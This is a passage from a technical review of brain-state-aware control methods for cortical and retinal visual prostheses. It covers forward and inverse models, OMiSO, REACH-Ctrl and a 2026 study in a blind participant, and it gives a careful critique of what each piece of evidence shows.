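These recordings support the claim that neural activity after a stimulation train begins is related to what the person sees, but they do not establish that activity before the train predicts it. The findings that Klink and the other experts discuss concern the response to stimulation, although his description of the 2025 method as adjusting stimulation to "ongoing brain activity" could suggest a prediction from the state of the cortex beforehand.

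An implant that measures the brain's response to a pulse train can detect that the train has failed and send a stronger one, but the person has already missed the first flash. Measuring the brain state beforehand could allow the implant to choose the right current the first time.

Activity after the train could still help to explain inconsistent phosphenes. If identical trains evoked a larger response in the visual cortex whenever the person saw something, the inconsistency could not come only from how readily the person reports a phosphene. As in the magnetic experiments, though, late activity may result from seeing the phosphene. The threshold search in the 2022 article includes such late signals, from up to a second after the train.

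To test prediction, researchers could fit a model such as

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bI* + *cS*

where *P* is the probability of a phosphene, *I* is the current and *S* is a measurement of brain state before the train. If *S* helps, *c* will differ from zero, and the model will predict new trials better than one that uses the current alone. Grani and colleagues recommended collecting suitable data in 2022, using currents that produce a phosphene half the time.

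The analysis would need different signal processing from that in *Beyond Sight*. Granley and colleagues filtered the recording both forwards and backwards in time and smoothed the spike counts over tens of milliseconds. This is reasonable for studying the response, but it can spread activity from after the start of a train into the period before it. Part of a large response would then be mistaken for earlier activity that predicts it. Researchers can avoid this by using only data from before the train, as a working implant would have to.

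*Prestimulation neuronal activity predicts visual awareness of phosphene* (*Brain Stimulation*, 2024) states its claim in its title and concerns electrical stimulation inside the skull. Its value for an implant depends on how much this earlier activity improves the prediction of a single trial. The improvement could be small, since a real effect in the magnetic experiments accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation.

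Earlier trains can also change the brain state. In the earlier example, the woman with the Utah array received ten identical trains two seconds apart and saw a phosphene only on the last four. If each train had been equally likely to produce a phosphene, four phosphenes would all fall at the end in only one of 210 cases. This is not a fair statistical test, because the example was probably chosen for being striking. Still, the order suggests that the stimulation gradually made the cortex more responsive. A recording before the seventh train might well have predicted the phosphene, but so might a count of the trains she had already received.

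## Control methods that take brain state into account

An implant that records ongoing activity could use that activity to adjust each pulse to the state of the cortex. Engineers have tested parts of this idea in monkeys, isolated retinas and computer simulations. Most of their methods target a chosen pattern of neural activity rather than a phosphene, because electrodes can record activity but not what a person sees.

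### Forward models

Researchers first deliver pulses with many different settings and record the activity before and after each one. They then fit a forward model, which predicts the response:

*r* = *f*(*u*, *s*)

Here *u* stands for the settings, *s* for the brain state just before the pulse and *r* for the response. The response may be a single firing rate or a list of rates, one for each recording electrode. The function *f* may be a straight line or a large neural network. The controller then chooses *u* to minimise

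‖*f*(*u*, *s*) − *r*goal‖², with *I* ≤ *I*max

where *r*goal is the target response, the double bars measure distance and *I*max is the highest current allowed. Open-loop stimulation leaves out *s*, so the same target always leads to the same settings. According to *Personalized Transcranial Electrical Stimulation* (2025), a review of stimulation through the scalp, conventional methods in that field often treat the brain as a passive electrical medium, which also leaves out *s*.

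The brain's state before a pulse helps predict the response partly because earlier activity continues through the pulse. *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025) tests whether the state also changes the effect of the pulse itself. The researchers estimated how each signal would have continued from the same starting value without stimulation, and subtracted this estimate from the recorded signal. The remaining response depended significantly on the starting value in 97.4 percent of channels, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. However, a statistically significant effect can still be too small to help a controller much.

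### An invented example with two states

In an invented example, a controller's target is 30 spikes a second. A current of *I* microamperes produces 10 + 0.5*I* spikes a second in state A and 5 + 0.4*I* in state B.

A fixed current of 50 microamperes gives 35 spikes a second in state A and 25 in state B. A state-aware controller solves each state's equation for the current that gives 30 spikes a second. It sends (30 − 10)/0.5 = 40 microamperes in state A and (30 − 5)/0.4 = 62.5 microamperes in state B. The table also shows two cases in which the controller does less well.

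| Controller | Current in A (μA) | Response in A | Current in B (μA) | Response in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed current | 50 | 35 | 50 | 25 |
| State-aware | 40 | 30 | 62.5 | 30 |
| State-aware, limit of 55 μA | 40 | 30 | 55 | 27 |
| State-aware, but mistakes each state for the other | 62.5 | 41.25 | 40 | 21 |

If the two states are equally common, the state-aware controller in this example uses 51.25 microamperes on average, slightly more than the fixed current. It makes the response more consistent but does not reduce the charge delivered.

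The controller has a larger squared error than the fixed current if it misreads the state more than about 24 percent of the time. A controller that accounted for how unreliable its readings were would keep its currents closer to 50.

The example also leaves out random variation within each state. If that variation had a standard deviation of 10 spikes a second, the fixed current would give a total standard deviation of 11.2 around the target. Adjusting the current with perfect knowledge of the state would only reduce that to 10.

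The right current also depends on the controller's target. Without current, the cortex produces 10 spikes a second in state A and 5 in state B. If the phosphene depends on the spikes the current adds rather than the total, the controller should aim for the same increase in both states. An increase of 20 spikes a second takes 40 microamperes in state A and 50 in state B, so 62.5 in state B would be too much.

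### Two ways to invert the model

In the example, one line of algebra gives the current needed to reach the target. Choosing the stimulation is harder with many electrodes. *OMiSO* (Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, 2025) chose five of 20 electrodes for each trial, from 15,504 possible combinations.

One approach is to run the forward model for each new target on every candidate stimulus, or on a well-chosen sample, and pick the one whose predicted response is closest to the target. The controller can adjust immediately to a new target or a lower current limit, but it has to finish the search before each pulse. If the model leaves out brain state, engineers can do the calculations once and store the results in a table. But if the model includes brain state, no table can cover every case, because brain state varies continuously.

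The alternative is to train an inverse model once:

*u* = *g*(*r*goal, *s*)

Training *g* may take hours, but afterwards *g* returns the settings almost at once. However, it is usually only approximate. Several combinations of electrodes may produce the same response, and a network that learns from examples of all of them may blend them into a combination that doesn't work.

Neither approach can correct errors in the forward model. A search may even favour settings because the model overestimates how well they will work.

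### Before the pulse or after an error

A controller that uses *s* adjusts the current before the pulse. A controller can also wait for the response, measure the error and correct the next pulse:

*I*next = *I* + *k*(*r*goal − *r*)

where *k* sets the size of the correction. This needs no measurement of the state beforehand and only a rough forward model, but the first response has already missed the target.

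Suppose the controller in the invented example sends 50 microamperes in state B and measures 25 spikes a second. With *k* at 2.22, roughly right for both states, it raises the next current to 61.1 microamperes. If the cortex is still in state B, it will respond with 29.4 spikes a second, close to the target. If it has switched to state A, it will respond with 40.6, and the error will be about twice as large as with a fixed current. When either state is equally likely at the next pulse, the average error is 5.6 spikes a second, compared with 5 for a fixed current.

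Adjusting the stimulation after an error helps only if the cause of the error is still present at the next pulse. This works well for thresholds that rise over weeks as tissue grows around the electrodes. When brain state changes within a fraction of a second, the controller needs to measure it before each pulse.

Definitions of "closed-loop" differ. *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS* (2026) describes magnetic stimulation with pulses timed by EEG. It calls existing methods of this kind open-loop because they follow a fixed rule and do not learn from the results. Under the broader definition given earlier, they are closed-loop because they use recorded brain activity to adjust stimulation before the pulse, even though they do not correct it afterwards.

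### OMiSO

OMiSO (Online MicroStimulation Optimization) does both. Minai and colleagues tested it in one macaque monkey with a 96-electrode Utah array in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The monkey saw a dot flash at one side of a screen, remembered its position for about a second, and then looked towards it. On about 80 percent of trials, the researchers stimulated the cortex while the monkey was remembering the position.

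Each trial followed a fixed sequence:

1. The system counted spikes in five successive periods of 50 milliseconds, which gave it the brain state.
2. It spent up to 50 milliseconds choosing five electrodes.
3. It stimulated them for 40 milliseconds, with 25 microamperes each.
4. It waited 10 milliseconds for the artifact to pass, then counted spikes for another 50 milliseconds to measure the response.

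Only the choice of electrodes varied. The current and the frequency, 50 pulses a second, stayed the same.

The activity of neurons tends to vary together, so a technique called factor analysis can summarise their spike counts in a few numbers. Minai and colleagues used five and chose two of them as the system's target, rather than trying to control every neuron separately. The states before and after stimulation can therefore each be plotted as a point on a flat map. Electrodes pick up somewhat different neurons from day to day, so the researchers rotated each day's map to match a reference day to combine the data.

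The researchers trained the forward model on trials with randomly chosen electrodes. Within the model, a convolutional network processed the stimulated positions on the array, and a recurrent network processed the five readings of brain state. In a separate comparison using data from six sessions, every version that included the brain state predicted the response better than a version that used only the electrodes. A model with only the brain state also did worse than the full model.

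To train the inverse model, the researchers took a brain state recorded from the monkey, picked five electrodes at random and used the forward model to predict the result of stimulating them. They treated that result as the target and the five electrodes as the right answer. After many such examples, the inverse model could use a brain state and a target to give each of the 20 electrodes a suitability score between 0 and 1. The system normally stimulated the five with the highest scores.

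When the researchers put the network's choices back into the forward model, the predicted responses missed the targets by about 0.13 units on the map. This inversion error was small compared with the trial-to-trial variation in activity without stimulation, which was about 0.7 units. But this check only compares one model with another, and does not test whether the forward model accurately predicts the brain's responses.

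### Updating the inverse model during a session

OMiSO's second addition is to keep learning during the session. After every five trials, the system revised its scores with a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization. It gave each trial a value of

*A* = *b* − |*r*goal − *r*|

where the bars measure the distance between the target and the response, and *b* is a fixed baseline of 0.6 or 0.7. If *A* was positive, the system raised the scores of the electrodes it had used, and if *A* was negative, it lowered them. The method limits the size of each revision, so a few unusual trials cannot change the model too much.

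The system also had to try electrodes it did not currently favour. At first it made a partly random choice on about half of the trials, but that share fell to one in ten after 30 to 40 trials and stayed there. Occasional poor choices are harmless in an experiment like this, but in a visual implant they could produce an unexpected phosphene or none at all.

The researchers compared OMiSO with other methods over 14 sessions. Using brain state without updating gave a smaller average error than using a fixed table of electrode patterns, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.3). Adding updates reduced the error further, though the result was borderline (p = 0.05). OMiSO also outperformed MiSO, the same group's earlier method, which updates its predictions but does not use brain state (p = 0.01).

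The comparison with MiSO is the best evidence that measuring brain state helps, but MiSO also updates itself differently, so some of the difference may come from the learning method. The comparison without updates avoids this problem, but the benefit of brain state there could easily have been due to chance. The state-aware method was at a disadvantage in that comparison because its inverse model was approximate, while the table was exact. Testing OMiSO with and without the state input, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the gain comes from measuring the state.

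Minai and colleagues point out that brain state may matter less when stimulation is strong, because the current may push the cortex into much the same state wherever it starts. They deliberately used weak stimulation, with 40-millisecond trains at 50 pulses a second, or only about two pulses per train. The trains usually used to produce phosphenes have far more pulses, so prior activity could well have less influence on their effects.

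Timing also limits the method. OMiSO stopped reading brain state 50 milliseconds before stimulation, which is half a cycle of a 10 Hz alpha rhythm. If the reading ended at the best phase, the pulse would therefore arrive at the worst phase unless the system forecast the rhythm. As built, OMiSO is better suited to states that last a few hundred milliseconds.

### Controlling activity with a linear map

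OMiSO needed neural networks partly because it allowed for the possibility that stimulating several electrodes together might have a different effect from the sum of their individual effects. Barzon, De and colleagues (2026) found in *Control of cortical population activity with patterned microstimulation* that a simpler model could work well. Their method, REACH-Ctrl, also controls activity in the macaque prefrontal cortex. In a short training period, it delivers random sequences of pulses through several electrodes and records the responses. From these responses, without a diagram of the connections between the neurons, it learns which patterns of activity a limited number of pulses can produce. It then calculates low-current sequences that move the activity towards a target.

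The method seems to work because, with weak stimulation, the response to a sequence of pulses is close to the sum of the electrodes' "stimulation fields", the local patterns of activity that each electrode adds. The response also depends modestly on history, presumably on earlier pulses in the sequence.

A general linear model of this kind has the form

*r* = *r*₀ + *CU*

where *r*₀ is the activity expected without stimulation, *U* lists the currents for every electrode and pulse, and each column of the matrix *C* contains the activity that one unit of current adds. If a controller minimises the squared error plus a penalty *λ* times the sum of the squared currents, the solution is

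*U* = (*C*ᵀ*C* + *λ*1)⁻¹*C*ᵀ(*r*goal − *r*₀)

where 1 is the identity matrix. A larger *λ* gives lower currents but a less accurate response. A computer can solve this equation directly, so it needs neither a long search nor a separate inverse network.

Assuming that the electrodes' effects add together also reduces the training data needed. With 20 candidate electrodes, a linear controller has to learn 20 fields for a single pulse, whereas a method that assumes nothing about combinations would have to learn the effects of all 15,504 possible sets of five. In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024) predicted the effects of stimulating single sites in an alert monkey from its spontaneous activity alone. This could help researchers choose promising electrodes without testing them all.

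The abstract of the REACH-Ctrl paper describes the control as highly accurate and robust across sessions, but gives no error figures and does not specify whether the controller measures brain state just before the pulses. A linear controller could take that state into account by replacing the average *r*₀ with a forecast from the latest recording. This would account for activity that continues through the pulse, as in the cat experiments, but a change in how strongly the neurons respond would require a different *C* for each state.

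Some target patterns of activity are impossible for any controller to produce. Barzon and colleagues found that the patterns they could produce overlapped substantially, but not completely, with naturally occurring ones. *Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Charge-Balanced Inputs* (2025) examines another restriction, that the charge in the two phases of a pulse must cancel. In a purely linear system, the second phase can undo part of the effect of the first, so the controller can push the activity in fewer directions. Varying the timing of the pulses can restore some or all of the lost directions. Real neurons are less restricted, because the second phase cannot undo a spike that the first has already triggered.

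### Choosing the next pulse in the retina

In *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, Shah, Phillips and colleagues (2024) used electrodes one at a time, which avoided most of the difficulty of combining them. They placed pieces of macaque and rat retina on an array of 512 electrodes, spaced 60 micrometres apart, and recorded from the ganglion cells.

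The researchers first tested each electrode at 40 currents between 0.1 and 4 microamperes. This gave them a "dictionary" of up to 20,480 pulses, listing the probability that each pulse would make each cell fire. They also estimated what each cell's spikes contribute to an image, so they could reconstruct a picture from all the cells' spikes.

To convey an image, the algorithm chooses pulses one at a time. It picks whichever pulse should bring the reconstructed picture closest to the target, given the predicted spikes from the pulses so far. It avoids cells it has just stimulated, since they need time to recover. Pulses can be 0.1 milliseconds apart, and the method assumes that the brain combines the resulting spikes over tens of milliseconds.

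The researchers compared their method with a fixed rule that turns the brightness of each part of the image into a current, as existing retinal implants do. Even after tuning for each electrode, the rule gave significantly less accurate pictures. A perfect algorithm with the same dictionary would have improved on their method by less than 10 percent, compared with more than 40 percent for perfect control over every cell. The main limitation was therefore the electrodes, which often activate several cells at once.

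One of the reconstructions used 8,448 pulses. At 0.1 milliseconds each, they would take 0.84 seconds, much longer than the period over which the brain is supposed to combine them. Shah and colleagues also propose stimulating distant electrodes at the same time, which would shorten the total.

In a direct test of the method in rat retina, the pictures stopped improving after about 225 pulses. The recorded spikes gave pictures similar to those predicted from the dictionary. However, the pulses were 3 milliseconds apart to make the spikes easier to identify, so the cells had 30 times longer to recover than they would at full speed.

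Shah and colleagues' algorithm bases each choice on the predicted effect of earlier pulses, not their measured effect, although they call the method dynamic and this test closed-loop. The algorithm does not measure the state beforehand, and if a cell fails to fire when expected, the next choice does not account for it.

This may matter little in the retina, where the current often excites ganglion cells directly. The researchers found that pictures from single trials looked much like the average over many trials. In the visual cortex, much of the response depends on synapses and on activity already present, so prediction errors would probably be larger. The same algorithm would then need a dictionary for each brain state, or a way to measure the response between pulses.

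### Learning from the user's choices

Every method above needs a target response, but nobody knows exactly which cortical activity produces the phosphene a person wants. Another approach is to ask the person for feedback. Granley, Chalk and colleagues (2023) developed a method that does this for retinal implants and tested it on simulated patients in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*.

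Their forward model predicts what a person sees rather than neural activity. Its inputs are the frequency, current and pulse duration at each of 225 electrodes (675 settings per image) and 13 numbers that describe the patient, such as the position of the implant and the typical size and elongation of the phosphenes.

The researchers trained a network, the encoder, to turn an image and the 13 numbers into settings. They passed these settings through the forward model and compared the predicted picture with the original image, rather than comparing the settings with a right answer. The network could therefore use any settings that gave a good picture, which avoids blending several right answers.

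For a new patient, the 13 numbers are unknown. The system proposes two versions of them, produces a picture with each and asks which the person prefers. It assumes that the probability of choosing the first version is

*P* = Φ(*q*₁ − *q*₂)

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ measure how good the two versions are for that person, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the versions are equally good, the probability is 50 percent, and a difference of 1 raises it to 84 percent. The system estimates *q* from the answers so far. It then pits the version it currently rates highest against the one whose chances in the comparison are most uncertain. Searching over 13 numbers is feasible with a modest number of questions, while searching over 675 settings for every image would not be.

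In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated patients with 17 students, who looked at simulated phosphenes on a monitor. The students made 60 choices between pictures of handwritten digits in each of three conditions. Afterwards, 16 of the 17 preferred the personalised encoder to both a simple brightness rule and an encoder set for an average patient. All 17 preferred it when the system's assumed thresholds were wrong by up to 300 percent, and 14 preferred it when the simulated patient fell outside the range used in training.

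The pictures were less accurate than in the earlier simulations, with a final error of 0.27 compared with 0.07. The students also agreed with the simulated patient's choices only about half the time, as often as random answers would. Schoinas and colleagues conclude that people judge pictures by more than the error in each pixel. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the system deliberately chooses uncertain comparisons. In either case, the students' strong preference at the end is better evidence for the method than the error score.

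These choices can correct for lasting differences between people but not for moment-to-moment changes, because once the system has found the 13 numbers, the encoder always gives the same settings for the same image. In the two-state example, the choices might lead to a compromise current of about 50 microamperes, which would still be too strong in one state and too weak in the other. A person also takes seconds to compare two pictures, and by then the brain state has changed.

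Changes in brain state could also make the choices less reliable. If one version of a phosphene was produced during a favourable brain state and the other during an unfavourable one, the person might prefer the first for that reason alone. Neither experiment tested this, because the simulations always produced the same picture from the same settings. Asking more questions would average out this effect, provided that each version was equally likely to be produced during a favourable state.

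A blind user could still help set the targets for a state-aware controller by identifying the phosphenes they prefer while the implant records the neural responses. The controller would then adjust the current before each stimulation train to reproduce those responses. This would work only if similar recordings reliably corresponded to similar phosphenes, which researchers would have to test against the user's reports.

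## The 2026 Neuron study: method, results and limits

In August 2026, *Neuron* published a study in which an artificial neural network designed the stimulation for an implant in a blind man's visual cortex. The network's predictions were based partly on activity recorded just before stimulation. Pehuén Moure of ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich, Jacob Granley of the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), and Fabrizio Grani of Miguel Hernández University were joint first authors.

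This account of the study is based on UC Santa Barbara's announcements and one longer press report, not on the journal article. The fullest announcement is *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026). Most of the numbers come only from the press report, *仿生眼迎来AI时刻* (2026), published in Chinese by the technology outlet DeepTech. None of these sources gives an effect size, so they show the direction of each result but not its size.

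### One participant, 26 days of experiments

The participant was a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight after a traumatic brain injury. In 2024 he received a 96-channel electrode array in his visual cortex at Hospital IMED Elche in Spain, and surgeons planned to remove it after six months. According to UCSB Computer Science, members of Michael Beyeler's laboratory at UCSB travelled to Spain and ran the experiments in Eduardo Fernández's laboratory. The work was part of the wider Spanish feasibility trial.

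The study used an existing implant, and *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain* (Herrick, 2026) describes the aim as improving that implant's performance. The AI chose the stimulation settings, and the array delivered the current and recorded the response as it would have without AI.

The man saw phosphenes, which UC Santa Barbara compares to flashes, stars or fireworks. He reported whether he saw one and, in some experiments, described its shape, size, brightness and colour.

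According to DeepTech, the researchers recorded responses to 5,818 random stimulations and 484 structured ones that used several electrodes. They did this on 26 days over about four months, averaging roughly 240 stimulations per experimental day. DeepTech does not define "structured", but it presumably means that the researchers planned the arrangement of electrodes.

Random settings are a sensible choice because they don't vary systematically with the state of the cortex, so researchers can estimate the effects of the settings and the cortical state separately. If the experimenters had turned up the current whenever the man seemed drowsy, drowsiness and strong currents would have occurred together in the data, and no model could have separated their effects.

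But 5,818 stimulations cover very few of the possible combinations. Even at a fixed current, an array of 96 electrodes has 4,560 pairs and about 61 million sets of five. If every random stimulation had used exactly two electrodes, the researchers could still have tried each pair only about once. The model therefore had to predict the effects of combinations that were not in its training data.

### Training the predictor

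The researchers' deep neural network was a forward model. It used the active electrodes, the current through each one and the neural activity just before stimulation to predict how nearby neurons would respond. DeepTech does not list pulse width or frequency among the inputs, so the researchers may have kept them constant.

During training, a computer compares each prediction with the recorded response and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. DeepTech reports that the network has about 1.2 million parameters, or around 200 for every random stimulation. Even if each stimulation yielded one measurement from each of the 96 channels, there would be only about 560,000 measurements to learn from.

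A network with more parameters than data can memorise its examples. Large networks often predict new cases well anyway, but researchers have to check this on data they kept out of the training. If they keep out trials picked at random, the network will have trained on other trials from the same days, so it could do well without coping with a new day. Keeping out whole days is a harder test and closer to how a patient would use the device. Neither UC Santa Barbara nor DeepTech describes how the researchers divided the data.

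The researchers delivered the network's patterns to the man's cortex and compared the recorded activity with the target. This test provides some evidence that the network had done more than memorise its training data, since a network that had only memorised it would probably have designed poor patterns.

### Searching for settings

According to DeepTech, the researchers used two methods to turn a desired response into settings.

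The first was a gradient search, which starts with a set of currents and uses the trained network to predict the response. The computer then calculates how a small change in each current would alter the distance between the predicted response and the target, adjusts all the currents slightly to reduce that distance, and repeats. Training works in much the same way, but adjusts the network's parameters instead of the currents. The search took 10 to 20 seconds per target. It can stop at a set of currents that no small change would improve, even when a very different set would be better.

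The alternative was an inverse model, a second neural network. It was slightly less accurate than the search but took only about 50 microseconds, at least 200,000 times faster. DeepTech considers this speed crucial for a prosthesis that has to keep up with a camera.

The difference also determines which brain changes each method could track. The table compares these methods and OMiSO with the 100-millisecond cycle of a 10 Hz alpha rhythm.

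| Method | Time to choose settings | Alpha cycles that pass meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 10 to 20 seconds | 100 to 200 |
| OMiSO | up to 50 milliseconds | up to half |
| Second network | about 50 microseconds | 0.0005 |

By the time the gradient search finishes, any measurement of alpha phase is useless. Slower features of brain state would last longer. Suppose the correlation between the state now and the state after a delay *d* falls as exp(−*d*/*τ*), where *τ* is the time over which the state persists. The share of the variance that an old measurement can still predict is then

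exp(−2*d*/*τ*)

If *τ* is one second, almost nothing remains after 10 seconds. If it is one minute, 72 percent remains after 10 seconds and 51 percent after 20. If it is an hour, 99 percent remains. A gradient search could therefore respond to a gradual loss of alertness or to a difference between days, but not to the split-second changes examined in the cat and magnetic experiments.

The second network is faster, but it can adjust to the current brain state only if it receives that state as an input. DeepTech mentions only the desired activity as an input, though the researchers may have included the state as well, as they did in the forward model. If they left it out, the network would return the same settings for the same target every time.

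The 50 microseconds are also only part of the delay. A device has to record for long enough to measure the state, remove any artifact from the previous train, and send commands to the electrodes. The state then continues to change during the train. DeepTech does not name the computer used to obtain the figure. A low-power chip that ran the network a thousand times more slowly would take 50 milliseconds, half an alpha cycle.

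A device could avoid waiting for the more accurate search by running it in advance for a small number of typical brain states. At 15 seconds per search, covering 100 targets for each of 20 states would take a little over eight hours, or one night. During the day, the device would look up the settings for the typical state nearest to the one it had just recorded. These settings would be approximate because real states fall between the typical ones, but they might be no less accurate than the second network's.

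### Better accuracy with less current

The patterns designed with the model produced the target activity more accurately than what UCSB Computer Science calls "conventional approaches" and needed less current. DeepTech describes the study as the first such test in the visual cortex of an awake person.

The sources do not identify the methods used for comparison, so it is hard to judge how impressive this result is. A linear model like the one Barzon and colleagues used in monkeys would be much harder to outperform than a fixed table of electrodes and currents. If the deep network also outperformed a linear model in the man's visual cortex, that would be good evidence that interactions between electrodes matter there.

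The choice of target also affects how close any controller can get. Suppose the response to identical stimulation varies uncontrollably, with a standard deviation of 10 spikes a second. A perfect controller will typically miss by about 10 spikes a second if the target is the average of many earlier responses, but by about 14 if it is a single earlier response, which has random variation of its own. An error figure would be hard to interpret without knowing which kind of target was used.

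"Less current" could mean less through each electrode or less in total. Spreading the current over more electrodes can lower the current through each one while raising the total, as it did with the groups of four electrodes in the woman with the Utah array. The announcements do not specify which fell.

A saving in current also does not show that the system was using brain state, because a controller can save current by avoiding electrodes that contribute little to the target. In the invented two-state example earlier, adjusting to the state made the response more consistent but used slightly more current than a fixed setting.

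### Prior activity or better modelling of the electrodes

The sources differ on what adaptation achieved. DeepTech reports that it improved "stability of perception". UC Santa Barbara says more cautiously that measuring resting activity allowed the model to adjust the stimulation pattern to the brain's current state, which "could be" a step towards reliable prostheses. A shorter UC Santa Barbara announcement describes what the design takes into account but reports no separate benefit from it.

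The network differed from simpler methods in at least two ways. It could represent interactions between electrodes, and it received the prior activity. Either difference could explain the better results, and comparing the complete system with a conventional method can't separate their effects. The invented figures below illustrate this using average squared error, with the conventional method set to 100.

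| Version of the method | If electrode interactions matter most | If brain state matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100 | 100 |
| Conventional, plus prior activity | 80 | 50 |
| Network without prior activity | 50 | 80 |
| Network with prior activity | 30 | 30 |

In both columns, the complete system reduces the error by 70 percent. The two middle rows are needed to explain why. Neither the UCSB announcements nor DeepTech reports a test of the network without prior activity as an input, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the state of the cortex.

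Researchers could get a first estimate of how much the forward model's predictions depend on prior activity without recruiting another volunteer. They could train a second version on the same 5,818 random stimulations, leaving out the prior activity, and compare its predictions with the original's. They could also give the original network the prior activity from a different trial. If its predictions hardly changed, the network was making little use of that input.

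Even a clear improvement would not prove that prior activity changes the effect of the current. That activity might help only because it continues through the stimulation, as in the cat experiments.

Prior activity can also reveal which day it is. Over four months, some needles will pick up fewer spikes as tissue grows around them, and others will begin to record different neurons, so each day's resting activity has its own pattern across the array. A large network could learn to recognise that pattern and apply what it had learned about stimulation on that day. This would be useful, but it would not depend on changes from one second to the next. To rule this out, researchers could subtract each day's average from the prior activity before training, leaving only changes within the day.

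Other evidence suggests that brain state might contribute only modestly. In the OMiSO experiment, using brain state without updates brought no significant benefit, even though the stimulation was weak. But that experiment involved a different part of the brain, and its network selected from far fewer electrodes.

### Seconds or days

UCSB Computer Science says the network accounts for the state of the cortex "at the time of stimulation". UC Santa Barbara and Herrick instead emphasize that responses fluctuate "from day to day", and DeepTech concludes that the researchers could predict and shape the activity despite obvious differences between days. In *AI正在颠覆“仿生眼”！失明人群离“看见”更近了一步*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang (2026) suggests that adjusting to changes in brain state could help a prosthesis work reliably over the long term.

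A recording made just before stimulation can contain information about both fast and slow changes, so its timing doesn't show which of them the system corrected.

For example, suppose an electrode's threshold varies between days with a standard deviation of 10 microamperes and within each day by the same amount. The total standard deviation is about 14. A device that measured the threshold perfectly each morning and used that value until evening would leave only the within-day deviation of 10, a 29 percent improvement, without responding to any momentary change. Researchers who pooled trials from all 26 days could easily attribute such an improvement to the brain's state before each train.

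The most direct way to test whether the system compensates for fast changes would be to repeat one target many times within an hour. On half of the trials, the device would use fixed settings that worked well on average that day. On the rest, it would choose new settings from the latest recording. If the system was compensating, responses would vary less with the new settings. The sources do not report such a comparison. It is also unclear from them whether the researchers calculated each pattern in the participant's tests from the activity immediately before it, or prepared the patterns in advance using typical or earlier states. With the gradient search, a pattern calculated from the latest activity would have been 10 to 20 seconds out of date by the time it was ready.

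If the researchers prepared the patterns in advance, the recordings influenced the stimulation mainly through the training of the network.

Minai and colleagues distinguish between differences in the brain's state before stimulation and changes in how it responds from a given state. Reading the prior activity cannot handle the second kind. For example, scar tissue around a needle might weaken the effect of the current but leave the resting activity much the same. A network with fixed parameters would keep setting a current that was now too weak. To correct this, the device would have to learn from its errors, as OMiSO did. Beyeler seems to have both abilities in mind when he says that a useful prosthesis "cannot rely on a fixed recipe" and has to learn how an individual brain responds. The announcements describe a trained network, but no updates to it during a session.

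Stimulation may change the state that a controller measures. At a congress near Alicante in October 2026, Aitor Morales-Gregorio of Charles University gave a talk whose title reports "prolonged and dose-dependent changes" in single neurons of human V1 after microstimulation, according to The Brain and the Chip's *World Research Congress Program Schedule* (2026). A poster by Adrián Villamarín-Ortiz, listed in The Brain and the Chip's *Poster Abstracts* (2026), concerns a network state that predicts reorganisation across stimulation sessions. If the effects of one train last for minutes, the activity before the next partly reflects recent stimulation. A controller could still use that activity, but a list of recent trains and their currents might provide some of the same information without a recording.

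### From a neural target to a phosphene

The researchers controlled the activity that the array recorded, but an implant for a blind person needs to control what that person sees. Beyeler acknowledges that "what we put into the brain is not necessarily what the person perceives".

The study's main evidence linking neural activity to perception is that activity recorded after stimulation predicted the man's reports better than the stimulation settings did. According to UCSB Computer Science, this held for the phosphenes' shape, size, brightness and colour. The result extends the Elche group's 2025 finding, which related neural activity to detection, brightness and the number of flashes. In Miguel Hernández University's *These findings represent an encouraging step toward developing a visual neuroprosthesis*, Fernández said of that earlier work that the team could now predict whether a given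 stimulation would produce a perception.

In one respect, this result is what anyone should expect. The settings can affect perception only by changing activity in the brain. If *u* stands for the settings, *a* for all the brain activity that follows and *p* for the percept, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

*M*(*a*; *p*) ≥ *M*(*u*; *p*)

where *M*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A complete recording of the brain would always be at least as informative as the settings. But an array about 4 mm wide records only a small sample of the relevant neurons, so it could easily have missed the activity that mattered. The result therefore suggests that the array captured a useful part of it.

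The stimulation settings changed from trial to trial, so this result does not show that the recordings explain why identical stimulation produces different phosphenes. The combined effect of several electrodes may be so complicated that a model cannot easily predict a phosphene from their currents, while the recorded response has a simpler relationship to the phosphene. The recordings would then give better predictions even if they did not help explain differences between repeated trials with the same settings. Comparing trials with identical settings would settle the question.

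As in the earlier experiments, late activity may also result from seeing the phosphene. Such activity could predict very well what the man was about to report, but it would be a poor target for a controller if producing it did not also produce the phosphene.

Even if the link is causal, its strength limits what neural control can achieve. If the recorded activity accounted for 40 percent of the variance in brightness, for example, holding that activity perfectly constant would leave the other 60 percent, so the standard deviation of the brightness would fall by only 23 percent. Nobody can calculate this limit for the participant without a figure for the strength of the link.

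Adaptation could even make some phosphenes less consistent. Different sets of electrodes may produce the same activity in the recorded neurons but different activity in the cells between and beyond them. Fixed settings always activate the same electrodes, whereas a controller that keeps switching electrodes might produce the target activity every time while the phosphene moves. If it moved the stimulation by three needles, or 1.2 mm, the phosphene could shift by about 0.3 degrees near the centre of gaze and 2.4 degrees far out in the visual field. Researchers could guard against this by letting the controller adjust the currents but not the choice of electrodes, though this would make it somewhat less accurate.

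Neural targets also leave out gaze, which may affect both whether and where a phosphene appears. A poster by María del Mar Ayuso Arroyave at the October congress is titled *Oculomotor Stability Predicts Phosphene Perception in a Blind Participant with Cortical Visual Neuroprosthesis*. Steady eyes might improve perception directly, or they might only indicate that the person is alert and paying attention. Either way, researchers who attribute missed phosphenes to brain state in an implant study should also record eye movements.

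DeepTech reports steadier perception, which would be the most important result for a patient, but gives no figure for it and does not explain how the researchers measured it. The UCSB announcements do not list it among the findings. Steadier perception could mean that the man saw a phosphene more often, that he described it more consistently, or something else.

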